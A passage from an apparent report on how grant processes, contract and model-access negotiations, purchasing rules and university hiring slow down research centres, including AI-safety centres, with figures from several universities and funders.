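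NSF has since loosened its rules for ordinary proposals. NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a memo to staff after a 43-day government shutdown, cut the minimum number of reviews from three to two. If staff cannot find two outside reviewers, a staff member may write the second review. Staff may also recommend an award without a panel discussion. Nine months later the agency was still far behind on awards. The changes may have prevented a worse backlog, but they could not make up for the shutdown and the loss of a third of the staff.

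### Other ways to shorten the wait

NSF's RAPID and EAGER grants are probably the closest public equivalents to Fast Grants. Both programmes were small before the pandemic, but their rules and staff were in place when it began. *Early stage funding markets for science* (Asparouhova, 2023) reports that RAPID awards grew from $11.5 million in 2019 to $120.1 million in 2020. NSF has since raised the maximum grant from $200,000 to $300,000 for RAPID and from $300,000 to $400,000 for EAGER, according to UCSF guidance. A centre might use EAGER to try a new method for testing AI agents. It could make a case for RAPID if a developer were about to withdraw a model it needed to study.

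NSF makes little use of these programmes. When it launched them in 2009, its director urged staff to spend up to 5% of their budgets on them, but even in 2020 the two together stayed below 3%, according to David's *A Decade of Small, Fast Grants at the NSF*. David, who runs a charity that makes small research grants, also cites a 2013 evaluation of a similar, earlier NSF scheme, in which one grant in ten was judged to have led to transformative results. He considers this an excellent rate, but that is hard to assess without the same figure for ordinary grants.

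In regranting, a funder gives each of several people a budget and lets them choose what to support. A regrantor who hears about a promising project at a conference can recommend it the same week, and the funder then does little more than legal checks. David's charity works roughly this way. A few dozen scientists choose the projects, and most grants are under $10,000. The charity had made about 250 grants in three years with one half-time employee. The Future Fund, which supported work on existential risk, ran a large regranting programme until FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind its money, collapsed in November 2022.

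Lotteries save reviewers more time than they save applicants. In the usual version, reviewers discard the weak proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. The British Academy has awarded its small research grants partly this way since 2022. Reviewers no longer have to rank the good proposals, but applicants still have to write them and wait for the draw. A lottery also creates the comparison group that Fast Grants lacked, since only chance separates winners from losers. A fast funder with more good applications than money could use a lottery to find out how much its grants achieve.

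Long, unrestricted funding saves more time than fast grants, because researchers who have it rarely need to apply at all. The Arc Institute in California, which Collison and Hsu helped to found in 2021, funds scientists for renewable eight-year terms without tying the money to a project. A typical grant at a large American research university lasts three years. A team funded by such grants would need nearly three in a row to cover eight years, and at a 20% success rate it would have to write about thirteen applications. An existential-risk centre with a reserve of unrestricted money could begin studying a new model without any funding decision. But few funders will commit so much money before they know what researchers will do with it, and those that do usually choose researchers who are already successful.

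### Speed, quality and who decides

Critics worry that quick decisions favour people the reviewers already know. The founders of Fast Grants had hoped to find good work outside the most famous universities and did not score applicants on where they worked. A large share of the grants still went to people at the top twenty institutions. The founders were surprised that scientists at such places lacked money, and the need may well have been real. But reviewers from leading universities who have only a few minutes for each application may also rely on names they recognise. Outsiders cannot tell how much this affected the awards without figures for where all the applicants worked.

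The problem is probably worse in AI safety, where the field is small and reviewers are likely to know many of the applicants. Knowing someone's earlier work makes a quick decision more accurate, which is much of the argument for regranting. But relying on that knowledge also makes it harder for newcomers to get money and easier for friends to fund each other. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the research areas in its 2025 call leaned towards those its staff knew well. A funder can reduce these risks by publishing its grants, barring reviewers from judging their collaborators and reserving some money for people it has never funded.

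A second worry is that quick review lets bad projects through. Suppose a funder has $10 million for 100 grants, and six months of careful review would cut the number of useless projects from 40 to 30. The review saves $1 million and delays 60 good projects by half a year. That delay is probably worthwhile if the projects are histories of arms control, but it may not be if they study how today's AI agents fail.

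IFP argues that in a crisis funders should care more about their biggest successes than about the average project. This makes sense when the worst outcome is wasted money. The argument is weaker for research that could do harm, such as testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, because one dangerous project may outweigh many good ones. A fast funder could send such proposals to a specialist and decide quickly on the rest.

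Even a useful result may need slow checking. The largest Fast Grant went to the TOGETHER trial, which Edward Mills of McMaster University helped to lead. In 2021 the trial's researchers reported that fluvoxamine, a common antidepressant, reduced hospital admissions among COVID-19 patients by up to 30%. Mills believes that no traditional funder would have paid for the trial. Later American trials found no clear benefit.

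Fast grants are also small. An average Fast Grant of $190,000 might not pay two researchers for two years after the university adds its costs, and Asparouhova found that most early-stage grants were below $1 million. Recipients usually have to apply to a traditional funder in the end. A centre might do best to use a fast grant for a pilot while it waits for a decision on a larger, traditional grant.

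Another concern is the power of donors. Stiffman reports that some of the scientists who spoke to David Peterson, a sociologist at Purdue University, see the new schemes as another attempt by technology entrepreneurs to disrupt an established institution. Others doubt that such small programmes can matter beside an agency that spends nearly $50 billion a year. Wealthy donors have shaped American science since Carnegie and Rockefeller, but in a field as small as existential risk, one foundation can have far more influence than any donor has over medicine. Private money can also disappear quickly, as the collapse of FTX and the end of Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund show.

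Public money has not been much safer lately. Agarwal reports that NSF told an American researcher in spring 2025 that it would fund two proposals, but the money never came and the researcher had to let two staff members go. The obvious precaution for a centre is to avoid relying on a single funder of either kind.

Whether large funders could copy Fast Grants is also in dispute. Mills thinks the model works only under people who want to disrupt the system, and doubts that a public agency's staff could run it. Cowen, who advises governments and foundations on the subject, told Borthwick that many want to change but have built up layers of bureaucracy that are hard to remove. Mills may be too pessimistic, since ordinary civil servants have run RAPID for years. But NSF has been reluctant to use it, which suggests that permission to move quickly isn't enough.

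### Grant design and the value of a proposal

Some people fear that small, short grants make researchers rush. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Tham tested part of this idea by surveying professors at the 150 American universities with the most research funding. They asked each professor how an imaginary grant of random size and length, which could pay for any research, would change their work.

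Professors offered larger or longer grants put less emphasis on speed, which fits the fear. Longer grants also made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure (a permanent post). The effects were small. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic amount, perhaps 15% to 30%, changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Neither size nor length affected how much the professors would focus on accuracy.

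Myers and Tham also estimated how much professors value money compared with time. In their model, a grant's value is proportional to A^γ × D^(1−γ), where A is the amount and D is the duration. They estimated γ at about 0.8, so 1% more money raises the value by about 0.8%, and 1% more time raises it by about 0.2%. On average, professors would give up about $50,000 for a grant to last one more year.

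These answers describe what people expect to do, and the experiment did not vary how long the funder takes to decide. The results still make it less likely that small grants do much harm to research quality. They need not conflict with the Fast Grants survey, in which 78% of respondents said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely. The professors' hypothetical grants already came with that freedom and differed only in size and length. Freedom to choose the topic may matter much more than either of these.

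The last argument for slow funding is that writing a proposal improves the research. A team that has to explain its method to strangers may discover that its sample is too small or that nobody has budgeted for the models. Reviewers may notice other problems, and even a rejected proposal can become the plan for a later project. But in the Fast Grants survey, 57% of respondents said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications.

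Most of this benefit probably comes from the first few pages of a proposal, where the team has to settle the question, the method and the cost. The later sections often exist to satisfy the funder's rules. A two-stage process like Open Philanthropy's keeps much of the benefit with less work. Applicants first write 300 words, which takes perhaps an afternoon, and only those with a real chance of funding have to write a full plan. A centre with unrestricted money can get the same benefit by asking two outside researchers to criticise a short plan within a week, before work starts.

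## Accepting awards, signing contracts and buying computing time

In the hypothetical timetable for the study of AI agents, signing the grant agreement took six weeks and buying access to the models took five. Universities that publish real figures report anything from a few days to several months. The time depends largely on the type of agreement. A charity's standard grant needs little discussion, but lawyers can spend a long time negotiating with a company that wants to approve the results before publication.

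### From the award letter to the project code

When an award arrives, the research office first checks what the funder has offered. UNC Charlotte's *OSRA Contract and Awards Negotiations* describes staff comparing the award with the proposal, the budget and any compliance requirements before they release it for set-up. If the funder has changed the budget, somebody has to cost the project again.

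The file then passes between offices. The University of Oxford's *Overview of Awarded Grant Management* describes the process in its paediatrics department. The lead researcher forwards the funder's letter to the department's grants office, which checks the costing and sends it to the central research office. Contracts staff there review and sign the agreement. The central office also reviews the costing, creates a project code and passes the file to research accounts. These hand-offs may help explain how one small grant at the Future of Humanity Institute could take 308 emails.

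Some delays occur because offices process work in batches. At Georgia Tech, the accounting team runs a report every two or three business days to find new awards that are ready for set-up, so an award that becomes ready just after one report isn't found until the next.

Other delays come from the order of the steps. In *Successful applications*, another University of Oxford department tells researchers that negotiations with collaborators start only after the university has signed the main agreement, so a project with a partner university has two negotiations in a row. Under the University of Kansas' *Service Level Agreement*, staff confirm during set-up that compliance approvals are in place. If a university won't open the account until the ethics committee has approved the study, ethics review delays even the programming, which involves no volunteers. A centre in this position can ask the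 university to release part of the budget for work that needs no approval.

### Indirect costs

Indirect costs are a project's share of university-wide expenses, such as buildings, libraries and the research office. An American university negotiates a rate with the federal government and applies it to most of a grant's direct costs. At a rate of 50%, a salary of $100,000 costs the grant $150,000. Private funders often pay a much lower rate, so the department may have to agree to cover the difference before the university accepts the money.

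The indirect cost rate can also distort the choice between renting and buying computing. Universities do not add indirect costs to large equipment bought with federal grants, but they normally add them to cloud services. At a 50% rate, renting $40,000 of computing takes $60,000 from the grant, while buying a $40,000 server takes only $40,000. Some universities waive the charge on cloud computing for this reason. A server is a poor substitute if the centre wants to study a model that its developer doesn't let anyone download.

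The Trump administration has tried to cap indirect costs on research grants at 15%, and Congress has blocked the cap. The White House budget office has also proposed rewriting the rules for federal grants. According to NAICU's *Proposed OMB Rules Would Have Wide-Ranging Effects on Federal Grantmaking*, the new rules would not change negotiated indirect cost rates, but would let grants pay publication costs only if the grant required them and the agency had approved them in advance. According to the University of Michigan, the rules would also require senior political appointees to review every discretionary award before it goes out and give agencies more freedom to terminate awards.

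Harvard University's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026) reports that Congress has blocked both the rewrite and unilateral changes to indirect-cost rates until 11 December 2026, and that leading senators want to extend the block on the rewrite. The National Science Foundation has proposed similar changes to its own rules, and AIP, a federation of physics societies, reports that it is unclear whether the block covers them. The new review could make a centre wait longer for an award letter, and easier termination would make hiring on a federal grant riskier.

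### Clauses that stall research contracts

A grant usually supports research that the university has designed, but under a contract the sponsor is often buying a result, so contracts cause more argument. Some companies send the university the contract they use for consultants, which gives the sponsor all the data and reports and often forbids publication. The University of Pittsburgh cannot sign such a contract without substantial changes, because it does academic research rather than selling commercial services. In a common compromise, the university keeps the results and gives the company a licence to use them.

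Ferguson (2025) points out that public research bodies may have a legal duty to act in the public interest and may need several of their offices to agree before they sign anything. Company negotiators who don't expect this can easily mistake it for obstruction.

Universities give way least on freedom to publish. Penn State accepts restrictions on publishing only for classified and export-controlled projects, according to its *Office of Sponsored Programs Processing Times*. In the late 1980s Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to compare the thyroid drug Synthroid with cheaper versions, under a contract with a clause that let the manufacturer block publication. She found that the drugs were equivalent. The medical journal *JAMA* was about to print the results in January 1995 when the company threatened legal action. The university would not defend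 her, and the study did not appear until 1997. Dong and her co-authors estimated that the cheaper drugs could save Americans $356 million a year. If a contracts officer had insisted on removing the clause, the study might have started a few weeks later but been published several years sooner.

Liability is another common problem. Companies often ask for an indemnity, a promise to pay the other side's losses if something goes wrong, but state law prevents many American public universities from giving one. Penn State also refuses to promise refunds to sponsors who are unhappy with experimental results.

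Data clauses involve more people. If a contract sets security standards, someone has to write a compliance plan and make sure the researchers follow it. Personal data also raises questions about where the university stores the records and when it deletes them. Minor points can hold up a contract too. Penn State mentions disagreements over payment schedules and reporting requirements.

### Agreements for access to AI models

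Most researchers get access to a model by opening an account and accepting the company's standard terms. This takes minutes, but the researcher may have no authority to bind the university. A centre has to negotiate an agreement to get something the public cannot buy, such as a model before its release, a version without some of its safety training, or records of how people use the model.

The first contract is usually a non-disclosure agreement, because the company won't discuss an unreleased model without one. A broad agreement may treat everything the researchers learn about the model as the company's secret, including flaws they discover themselves. A safer version requires the company to mark what is confidential, excludes the centre's own results and sets an end date.

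The company may then ask to review papers before publication. Universities commonly accept a review of 30 to 60 days in which the company can ask them to take out its confidential information, but they resist any right to block the paper. American universities resist this partly because export-control law largely exempts research that they are free to publish. If a sponsor can block publication, the project may lose that exemption, and some foreign colleagues might need a licence to work on it. A review that only protects the company's own confidential information does not remove the exemption.

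Even a limited review takes time, and at 14 index points a year, the best AI models improve by about 2.3 points in 60 days. But if the paper explains how to get round a model's safeguards, the company has a good argument for some delay to fix the problem. Software-security researchers often allow 90 days for a fix. The agreement should state how long the company has and let the researchers publish if it misses the deadline.

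AI companies forbid customers to ask their models for help with weapons or malicious software, but a researcher testing whether a model refuses such requests has to make them. Ordinary research contracts rarely create this conflict. The company's automated checks may then suspend the researcher's account mid-experiment. In 2024 hundreds of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith safety research from suspensions and legal action. A centre can ask for a written exemption that names its accounts and the tests it plans to run. It may need another exemption to train a small model on a large one's answers, since companies often forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models.

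The centre would also benefit from asking for access to later models on the same terms. If the contract names a single model and the company replaces it during the ethics review, the centre has to negotiate again or study the old model.

The company usually has the stronger position in these negotiations because it can offer the access to someone else. A centre that cannot get acceptable terms can still test the public version under standard terms. It will learn less about how the model works, but it will not need the company's permission to publish an unwelcome result.

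### How long negotiation takes

Penn State publishes some of the most detailed figures. It counts the days from when its research office receives an agreement until both parties have signed it.

| Type of agreement at Penn State | Median days, 2022–23 | Median days, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations and associations | 7 | 9 |
| New federal grants | 14 | 13 |
| Research and other contracts with companies | 22 | 14 |
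| Non-disclosure agreements with companies | 34 | 41 |
| Agreements to use another party's data | 67 | 51 |
| All agreements | 10 | 8 |

The overall median of eight days understates how long agreements for new projects take, because almost a quarter of the agreements were routine changes to existing federal awards, which typically took two days. The slow cases matter more to a centre. In engineering, a fifth of the agreements for incoming awards took longer than 38 days, and in health and human development a fifth took longer than 53 days. Penn State links such cases to research on people, data security, export controls and complex negotiations. Research on AI agents could involve most of these.

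In the Penn State figures, non-disclosure agreements took almost three times as long as contracts with companies, even though they involve no money. A centre that has to sign one before it can discuss model access should probably begin with that agreement. The figures leave out security reviews, which may be the longest step for an agreement about AI.

The University of Leeds' *How to engage the Contracts team* gives an average of 68 days, counted from when the team has all the information it needs and including time with the other party. A few very slow contracts can raise an average more than a median, so these figures do not show that Leeds is slower than Penn State. The Leeds team aims to send its first response within ten working days and later ones within five. If it met those targets and responded four times, it would use up to 25 working days, or five weeks. The rest of the time would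 go on waiting for the other party, internal approvals and signatures.

Agreements to sponsor research take longer when people count from the first conversation. For its *1-Minute Survey* in January 2022, UIDP, an American association of universities and companies, asked its members how long it took to get from first contact about an agreement to a signed contract. Of the 64 who replied, 44% estimated three to six months, 22% less than three months and 19% ten months or more. Among university members, 71% estimated six months or less, while 54% of company members estimated seven months or more. Only about 13 companies replied, so the company figure represents roughly seven people. Their longer estimates may still be right, because a company starts counting when its own staff begin discussing the project, perhaps months before the university's contracts team hears of it.

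The workload helps to explain the waits. Research Consulting's *Research Contracts Benchmarking 2023 Public Report* (2024) covered 24 British and Australian universities, where the equivalent of 240 full-time staff completed 22,465 new contracts in a year. That is about 94 each, or nearly two a week, including the simple ones. The University of Nottingham (2023) reported that it cut completion times by 60% after putting more resources into its contracts team and changing its processes. It did not separate the two effects, but the result suggests that some of the delay came from the university rather than the other party.

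### Purchasing thresholds

Once the project has a code, the centre can start buying. Purchasing rules require more competition between suppliers as the price rises, so a small difference in price can change which procedure applies.

| Money or buyer | Threshold in late 2026 | What the university must do above it |
|---|---|---|
| US federal grant | $15,000, or up to $50,000 if the university certifies a higher limit | Obtain quotes from several suppliers |
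| US federal grant | $350,000 | Advertise publicly, invite bids or proposals, and analyse the price or cost |
| UK university covered by the Procurement Act 2023 | £207,720, including value added tax (VAT) | Follow the Act, normally with an advertised competition |

The American thresholds apply to both public and private universities, but only when they spend federal grant money. Purchases made with a private foundation's grant fall under the university's own policy, which may use the same limits for convenience. The government raised the two standard thresholds from $10,000 and $250,000 (Federal Register, 2025). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Guidance for Federal Grants* (2025), a university can buy below the lower threshold without competing quotes if it considers the price reasonable and keeps evidence to support that.

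A university can raise this first limit to $50,000 by certifying each year that it qualifies, for example because its last audit rated it low-risk. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procurement methods* also allows a higher limit with federal approval. UConn's *Uniform Guidance* records that in 2023 the University of Connecticut chose a lower limit, $24,999, to match its state's rules. A centre whose university still uses $15,000 could reasonably ask the university why it hasn't raised the limit.

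In Britain, *PPN 023*, a government notice to public bodies, set new thresholds for purchases that begin on or after 1 January 2026. LUPC's *New financial thresholds from 1 January 2026* lists the threshold for universities as £207,720 including VAT, or £173,100 before VAT at 20%. A contract priced at £175,000 before VAT is therefore over the threshold, because it comes to £210,000 with VAT.

Many British universities are outside the Act. It covers non-commercial bodies that get most of their funding from public sources or are under public control. Oxford announced in The London Gazette that less than half of its income from August 2025 to July 2026 would be public funding, so the Act would not apply to its purchases in that period. It has to repeat the calculation each financial year. The University of Bath's *Notification that the University has opted out of the UK Procurement Act* says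 that Bath has been outside the rules since August 2022, though it may choose to follow them for some purchases. The law firm Pinsent Masons says that a growing number of universities are declaring themselves outside the rules. *When do the UK public procurement rules apply*, by the law firm TLT, notes that some Scottish public bodies follow separate rules.

Universities outside the Act still have their own purchasing rules, which can apply to smaller purchases than the Act covers. Oxford's £125,000 limit, for example, is well below the legal threshold.

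### A purchase of $49,000 and one of $51,000

Suppose a federal grant funds the study of AI agents at Colorado State University, and the team needs to rent computing time. The university's *Dollar Thresholds* sets a $50,000 limit on purchases without competing quotes. For a $49,000 order, the team records why the price is reasonable and requests a purchase order. For a $51,000 order, it has to complete a price-reasonableness form, and federal rules require quotes from several suppliers.

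Michigan Tech's *External Sponsored Projects Procurement Guidelines* accept an email from a supplier or a printout of a price from a website as a quote. Cloud companies publish their prices, so a researcher could collect three quotes in an afternoon. The extra $2,000 would then add a day's work and perhaps a longer wait in the purchasing office. At a university with a $15,000 limit, both orders would need quotes.

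When a study is about a particular AI model, another company's model is no substitute, so the team can ask to buy access from a single supplier without competition. Federal rules allow this when only one source can meet the need, when there is an emergency, when the funder approves in writing, or when the university has looked for competitors and found too few. But the rules also treat requiring one brand, with no equivalent allowed, as a restriction on competition. A good justification explains why the research question requires this model, not just that the team has used it before.

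Some leading models are also available through several cloud companies. A team buying one of these models can't claim that there is only one supplier, even though there is only one developer, so it may as well collect quotes.

A purchase can also cross a threshold after the team places the order. AI companies charge by use, and agents that work for hours can use far more than expected. If the team orders $49,000 of access, runs out and needs another $4,000, the total is $53,000, and an auditor may ask why the team did not get quotes at the start. It is safer to choose the purchasing procedure based on a high estimate and set a spending cap on the account.

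Universities watch for orders split to stay below an approval limit because splitting can hide fraud, as it did at Yale. Jamie Petrone, a finance administrator at Yale's medical school, could approve purchases below $10,000 on her own. According to federal prosecutors, from 2013 she ordered computers and tablets that the school did not need, split the purchases into orders below her limit and sold the equipment through an outside business. Some of the purchases were recorded as equipment for medical studies. Yale lost more than $40 million before the scheme ended in 2021, and a judge sentenced her to nine years in prison in 2022.

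Each order was for less than $10,000, so the thefts must have required over 4,000 of them. Requiring a second signature on small purchases might have stopped her, but it would have delayed every honest researcher at the school. Regular checks of each department's total spending with each supplier would probably have exposed the scheme much sooner, without slowing individual orders.

### Security and privacy checks

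Even cheap software can need another review, because it can leak as much data as an expensive tool. Information-security staff ask where the supplier stores data, who can read it and how soon the supplier would report a breach. For an AI model, they also ask whether the supplier keeps the researchers' prompts or uses them for training. If the study sends personal data to the model, a British university will need a data-processing contract with the supplier and may have to formally assess the risks to volunteers.

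The easiest way to shorten this review is to send less data. The agent study could give the office workers invented documents and store the workers' names on a university server, so that the AI company receives no personal data. Many American universities also accept a standard security questionnaire that a supplier completes once for all of them. A new AI company may not have completed it, so it is worth asking before the grant begins.

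### Ways to shorten the wait

The University of Manchester asks researchers to contact its contracts team as soon as a collaboration looks likely, partly because contract terms that conflict with the project's design cause rework. At Leeds, a contract cannot be sent for signature until the university has completed its risk checks, so a missing form can hold up an agreement that both sides have already accepted.

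**Template agreements** save the most time when the other party accepts them unchanged. The University of Houston's *Sponsored Research Agreement* says researchers can skip its negotiation steps if a company signs the university's standard form. Britain's Lambert templates have a more mixed record. *Collaborative Research between Business and Universities*, which evaluated them eight years after their launch, found that just over 60% of those who knew of the templates agreed that they saved both time and money. UIDP's *The Contracting Conundrum* (2024) concedes that contracting is still contentious despite such efforts. Standard research templates are also unlikely to cover the testing of AI models. A centre that has negotiated one good agreement with an AI company could turn it into a master agreement and add a short order for each new project.

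**Spending before the award is final** can let work start before the contract is signed. The Oxford department that warns that contracts can take several months can usually open a temporary code so that work can begin. Many American federal grants also let universities spend money up to 90 days before the start date, at their own risk. Renting computing by the month is a fairly safe way to spend early because the centre can stop at any time, whereas a salary is much harder to cancel.

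**Pre-approved suppliers** spare the centre a new bidding process and often a new security review. Colorado State staff, for example, can use the university's price agreements for purchases up to $150,000. But universities negotiate these agreements every few years, so the newest AI companies may not be included. Buying through an approved cloud company can solve this if that company offers the model the centre wants with the necessary features. Some centres ask an outside charity to buy for them.

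**National computing allocations** give researchers time on public supercomputers without a purchase. In the United States, the National Science Foundation's ACCESS programme has offered small allocations for little more than a short description of the work, while the largest ones need a full proposal. Britain has built public machines for AI research in Bristol and Cambridge. Public supercomputers are well suited to training models or examining the inner workings of models that anyone can download. They are of little use for testing a closed model that runs only on computers belonging to its developer or the developer's partners. A large allocation also requires another application and more waiting.

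**Gifts of credits** from AI companies avoid purchasing rules because the centre spends nothing. Agreements for gifts and small grants from companies took a median of nine days at Penn State, compared with 14 for contracts. But a gift of credits may be too small for a long experiment or expire before the ethics committee has approved the study, and the company's usual terms of use still apply. Accepting a gift can also make the centre reluctant to criticise the donor. Federal rules bar staff with a conflict of interest from choosing a supplier, so someone who benefits from a company's credits should not decide whether to buy more from it with a federal grant. A centre can reduce the other risks by accepting credits only for pilot tests, paying for the main experiment itself and disclosing the credits in its papers.

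## Recruiting researchers

In the hypothetical timetable for the study of AI agents, recruiting two researchers took twelve weeks, longer than any other step. Some American universities plan for hiring to take about that long. In Britain it is likely to take longer, because a researcher may have to give up to three months' notice.

### From the request to the first day

Under the University of Oxford's *Planning a recruitment*, a manager first writes a business case, gets permission from the department or division, and confirms that the funding covers the whole contract. Some posts need further approval. Oxford's medical division, for example, must also approve any post that gets less than 80% of its funding from outside sources. A centre that tops up a small grant with university money could face this extra step.

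Specialist staff then assess the duties in the job description and set the pay grade. Oxford does not let a department advertise the job until this is done. It has generic descriptions for many common roles, which save managers the time needed to write a new description and have it graded.

Oxford recommends advertising for two to four weeks. A panel then shortlists, interviews and recommends one candidate to the head of department, while administrators collect references and check the person's right to work. In Oxford's example of good practice, the contract goes out in the seventh week after the advertisement appears. If approval and grading took three weeks before the advertisement, a candidate with one month's notice would start in about week 14 of the whole process, and one with three months' notice in about week 23.

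Few universities publish times for each stage of hiring, and most of the published times are plans or targets. *UA Staff Posting/Hire Timeline* (2022), from the University of Arizona's medical college, allows 56 business days in total, or about eleven weeks. The table also draws on UC Davis's *Making Progress on Work that Matters*, the University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Hiring Process Planning and Timeline Document*, the University of Essex's *Recruitment timelines*, and guidance from Columbia University and Canada's Lakehead University.

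| Stage | Time | University and posts |
|---|---|---|
| Central review of the vacancy | 9.4 days (measured) | UC Davis, campus staff |
| Creating and approving the post | 10 business days (planned) | University of Arizona, medical-college staff |
| Job grading | 3–5 business days for an existing job description, 10–30 for a new one (planned) | University of Maryland, Baltimore, staff |
| Complete paperwork to advertisement | 5 working days (target) | University of Essex, advertised posts |
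| Advertising | At least 30 calendar days (rule) | Columbia University, academic posts |
| Shortlisting, interviews and selection | 30 business days (average) | Lakehead University, staff groups not stated |
| Pay approval to accepted offer | 42.4 days (measured) | UC Davis, campus staff |
| Offer letter to first day | 14 business days (planned) | University of Arizona, medical-college staff |

The UC Davis figures come from real recruitments and could describe the hiring of a research centre's administrator, but they would not cover most of the centre's posts. According to UC Davis' *Workforce Management Program*, the vacancy review applies to staff, while faculty and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) go through a separate process.

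UC Davis says both times have fallen since September 2025, from 11.3 and 48.2 days, but doesn't state the period it measured. It also had fewer vacancies to fill, which may explain some of the improvement. The newer times add up to 51.8 days, excluding the department's own approval, the wait for pay approval and the new employee's notice period.

The committee's meeting schedule probably accounts for much of the 9.4 days. When the review began, the committee met on Tuesdays to consider requests that had arrived by noon the previous Friday. A request therefore waited between 4 and 11 days, or about 7.5 on average if requests arrived evenly through the week. Letting one member approve routine cases between meetings would cut most of this wait.

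Lakehead University reduced its planned recruitment time from 71 business days to 49. Hiring committees take 30 of those days, so recruitment would still take six weeks even if administrators did everything else instantly. A centre can shorten this stage by booking the panel early, putting the interview date in the advertisement and reading applications as they arrive.

British universities do not seem unusually slow to hire once they have approved a post. Eploy's University of East Anglia case study (2024) gives a time to hire of 43 days, and Oleeo's *University of the Arts London (UAL)* gives an average of 6.3 weeks to an offer. Both companies sell recruitment software. HRreview's *Hiring slows as employers take twice as long to fill vacancies* cites a survey of 900 human-resources leaders that put the average for employers at eight weeks. But employers start counting at different points,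 and a count that starts with the advertisement leaves out the approvals that researchers complain about.

### Faculty posts, research posts and AI companies

Hiring for permanent faculty posts usually follows the academic year. An American department typically advertises in autumn, interviews in winter and expects the new professor to start the following August. If it gets permission to hire too late for the autumn round, it may have to wait another year, because the strongest candidates apply to many universities at the same time.

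Research posts can start in any month, and their hiring rules are often lighter than those for tenure-track faculty. The process map in NC State University's *Recruitment and Hiring of EHRA Tenured / Tenure-Track Faculty* (2023) requires departments to advertise outside the university for at least 20 business days. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Hiring Research Faculty*, state law requires research posts to be advertised even when the department already has someone in mind, but only for three days.

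Administrative steps can delay the hiring of researchers. In NC State University's *COS Recruitment and Hiring of Postdoc Employees Process Map* (2019), each human-resources step can take up to three business days, and a request that needs correction goes back to the department. Checking a foreign degree can further delay the researcher's start.

AI companies also put candidates through several rounds. OpenAI's *Interview guide* tells candidates to expect an answer within about a week after each of four stages (the application, first call, skills test and final interviews). Those waits could add up to four weeks, plus the time needed to arrange the calls and tests. A well-organised university panel is not much slower, so companies probably hire faster mainly because they authorise hiring sooner and pay enough for candidates to accept quickly.

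Independent institutes can test candidates more thoroughly than most universities do. METR's *Careers* describes paid take-home tests, interviews and a paid in-person trial that typically lasts two days. A panel that relies on publications and a short interview learns less about how a candidate works.

The gap in pay is much larger than the gap in speed. The figures below come from job advertisements by METR (2026), by Anthropic for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), and by the University of Oxford for mathematics fellowships and a *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in Metamorphic Geochemistry*.

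| Employer and post | Annual salary |
|---|---|
| METR, member of technical staff | $285,548–$503,116 |
| Anthropic, AI-safety researcher or engineer | $350,000–$500,000 |
| University of Oxford, three-year fellowship in mathematics, including machine learning | £43,984–£47,779 |
| University of Oxford, three-year postdoc in geochemistry | £39,424–£43,984 |

METR's lowest salary is more than four times the top of the Oxford fellowship range at recent exchange rates. METR is a nonprofit, so equity is not the only reason researchers can earn more outside a university. The comparison exaggerates the gap for similar people, because METR and Anthropic often want experienced engineers and the San Francisco area is expensive. An older advertisement for the same kind of job at Anthropic offered $315,000 to $340,000, plus equity.

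A university can offer more freedom to choose questions and publish the answers, and some researchers will accept much lower pay for that. Faster hiring will help recruit candidates who prefer the university but can't turn down another job while they wait for its decision. It won't attract people who mainly want a high salary.

### Hiring across disciplines

An existential-risk centre may need a computer scientist, a philosopher and a specialist in arms control, but it usually belongs to a single department. The University of Oxford advertised for a research fellow in AI security at its Global Cybersecurity Capacity Centre, which is part of the Department of Computer Science. The centre is also a programme of the Oxford Martin School, which supports interdisciplinary research, and the centre gets most of its money from the British foreign ministry.

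If such a centre's panel includes only computer scientists, it may undervalue a good candidate from another field. Computer scientists often publish at conferences, philosophers in journals, and policy researchers in reports to governments. The University of Cambridge asks panels to judge the quality of the work, not where it appeared, but this helps only if somebody on the panel can judge work in the candidate's field. Oxford lets departments invite an outside expert, and a centre could choose that person before advertising the post to avoid a delay later.

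Required credentials can also exclude strong candidates. Universities commonly ask research fellows for a doctorate, although some good AI-safety researchers learned the work at companies or through short training programmes. OpenAI describes its hiring as "not credential-driven". Under University of Oxford guidance, managers should not demand qualifications that the job does not justify, so a director at Oxford has grounds to ask for "a doctorate or equivalent research experience". The director should settle the criteria before advertising, because loosening them later would be unfair to people who read the original advert and did not apply.

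Joint appointments can double the number of approvals needed to hire a researcher. Two departments have to agree on the duties, divide the salary and decide who will judge the person's work, and a hiring freeze in either one can stop the appointment. For a two-year research post, it is usually simpler to have one department employ the person and the other offer an unpaid affiliation.

University pay scales make it hard to pay more in fields where companies compete for researchers. The Oxford mathematics fellowships offer the same salary in machine learning as in mathematical biology or numerical analysis, even though AI companies compete mainly for machine learning researchers. Without equal pay, two fellows with the same duties may earn very different amounts, but equal pay leaves a centre with little to attract an engineer who has a company offer. Some universities allow market supplements,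 though these need another approval.

### Hiring freezes in 2025 and 2026

The American freezes began early in 2025, after the Trump administration announced a 15% cap on indirect costs for NIH grants. Columbia's medical school paused hiring on 11 February. The cap would have cost Columbia's health sciences $111 million, according to a New York Times estimate cited by Higher Ed Dive. OPB's *universities freeze hiring over federal funding concerns* (2025) reports that Stanford, Cornell, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several other universities had also frozen hiring by mid-March.

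The universities mainly blamed uncertainty about federal money. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a judge had temporarily blocked the NIH cap by the end of March. But universities could still lose the case, which gave them good reason to delay multi-year commitments.

The University of California also announced a freeze that spring. UC Davis stopped every staff recruitment in which it had not made an offer by noon on 26 March, even if candidates were waiting for interviews. The UC Davis committee warned that it would approve very few requests and allowed no appeals. Departments with an approved vacancy had to consider laid-off staff before advertising.

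The committee exempted no post because of its funding source, even when a grant covered the whole salary. This frustrates researchers, because leaving such a post empty saves the university little. But a university may still have obligations to an employee when the grant ends, and an outside hire can take a job that a laid-off colleague could do. Freezes can also affect existing researchers. During one at the University of Oxford, a central panel had to approve extensions of fixed-term contracts.

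Some universities leave posts vacant to save money. California State University Channel Islands recommended leaving vacancies unfilled during a 90-day period, and acknowledged that evaluating each one could slow hiring.

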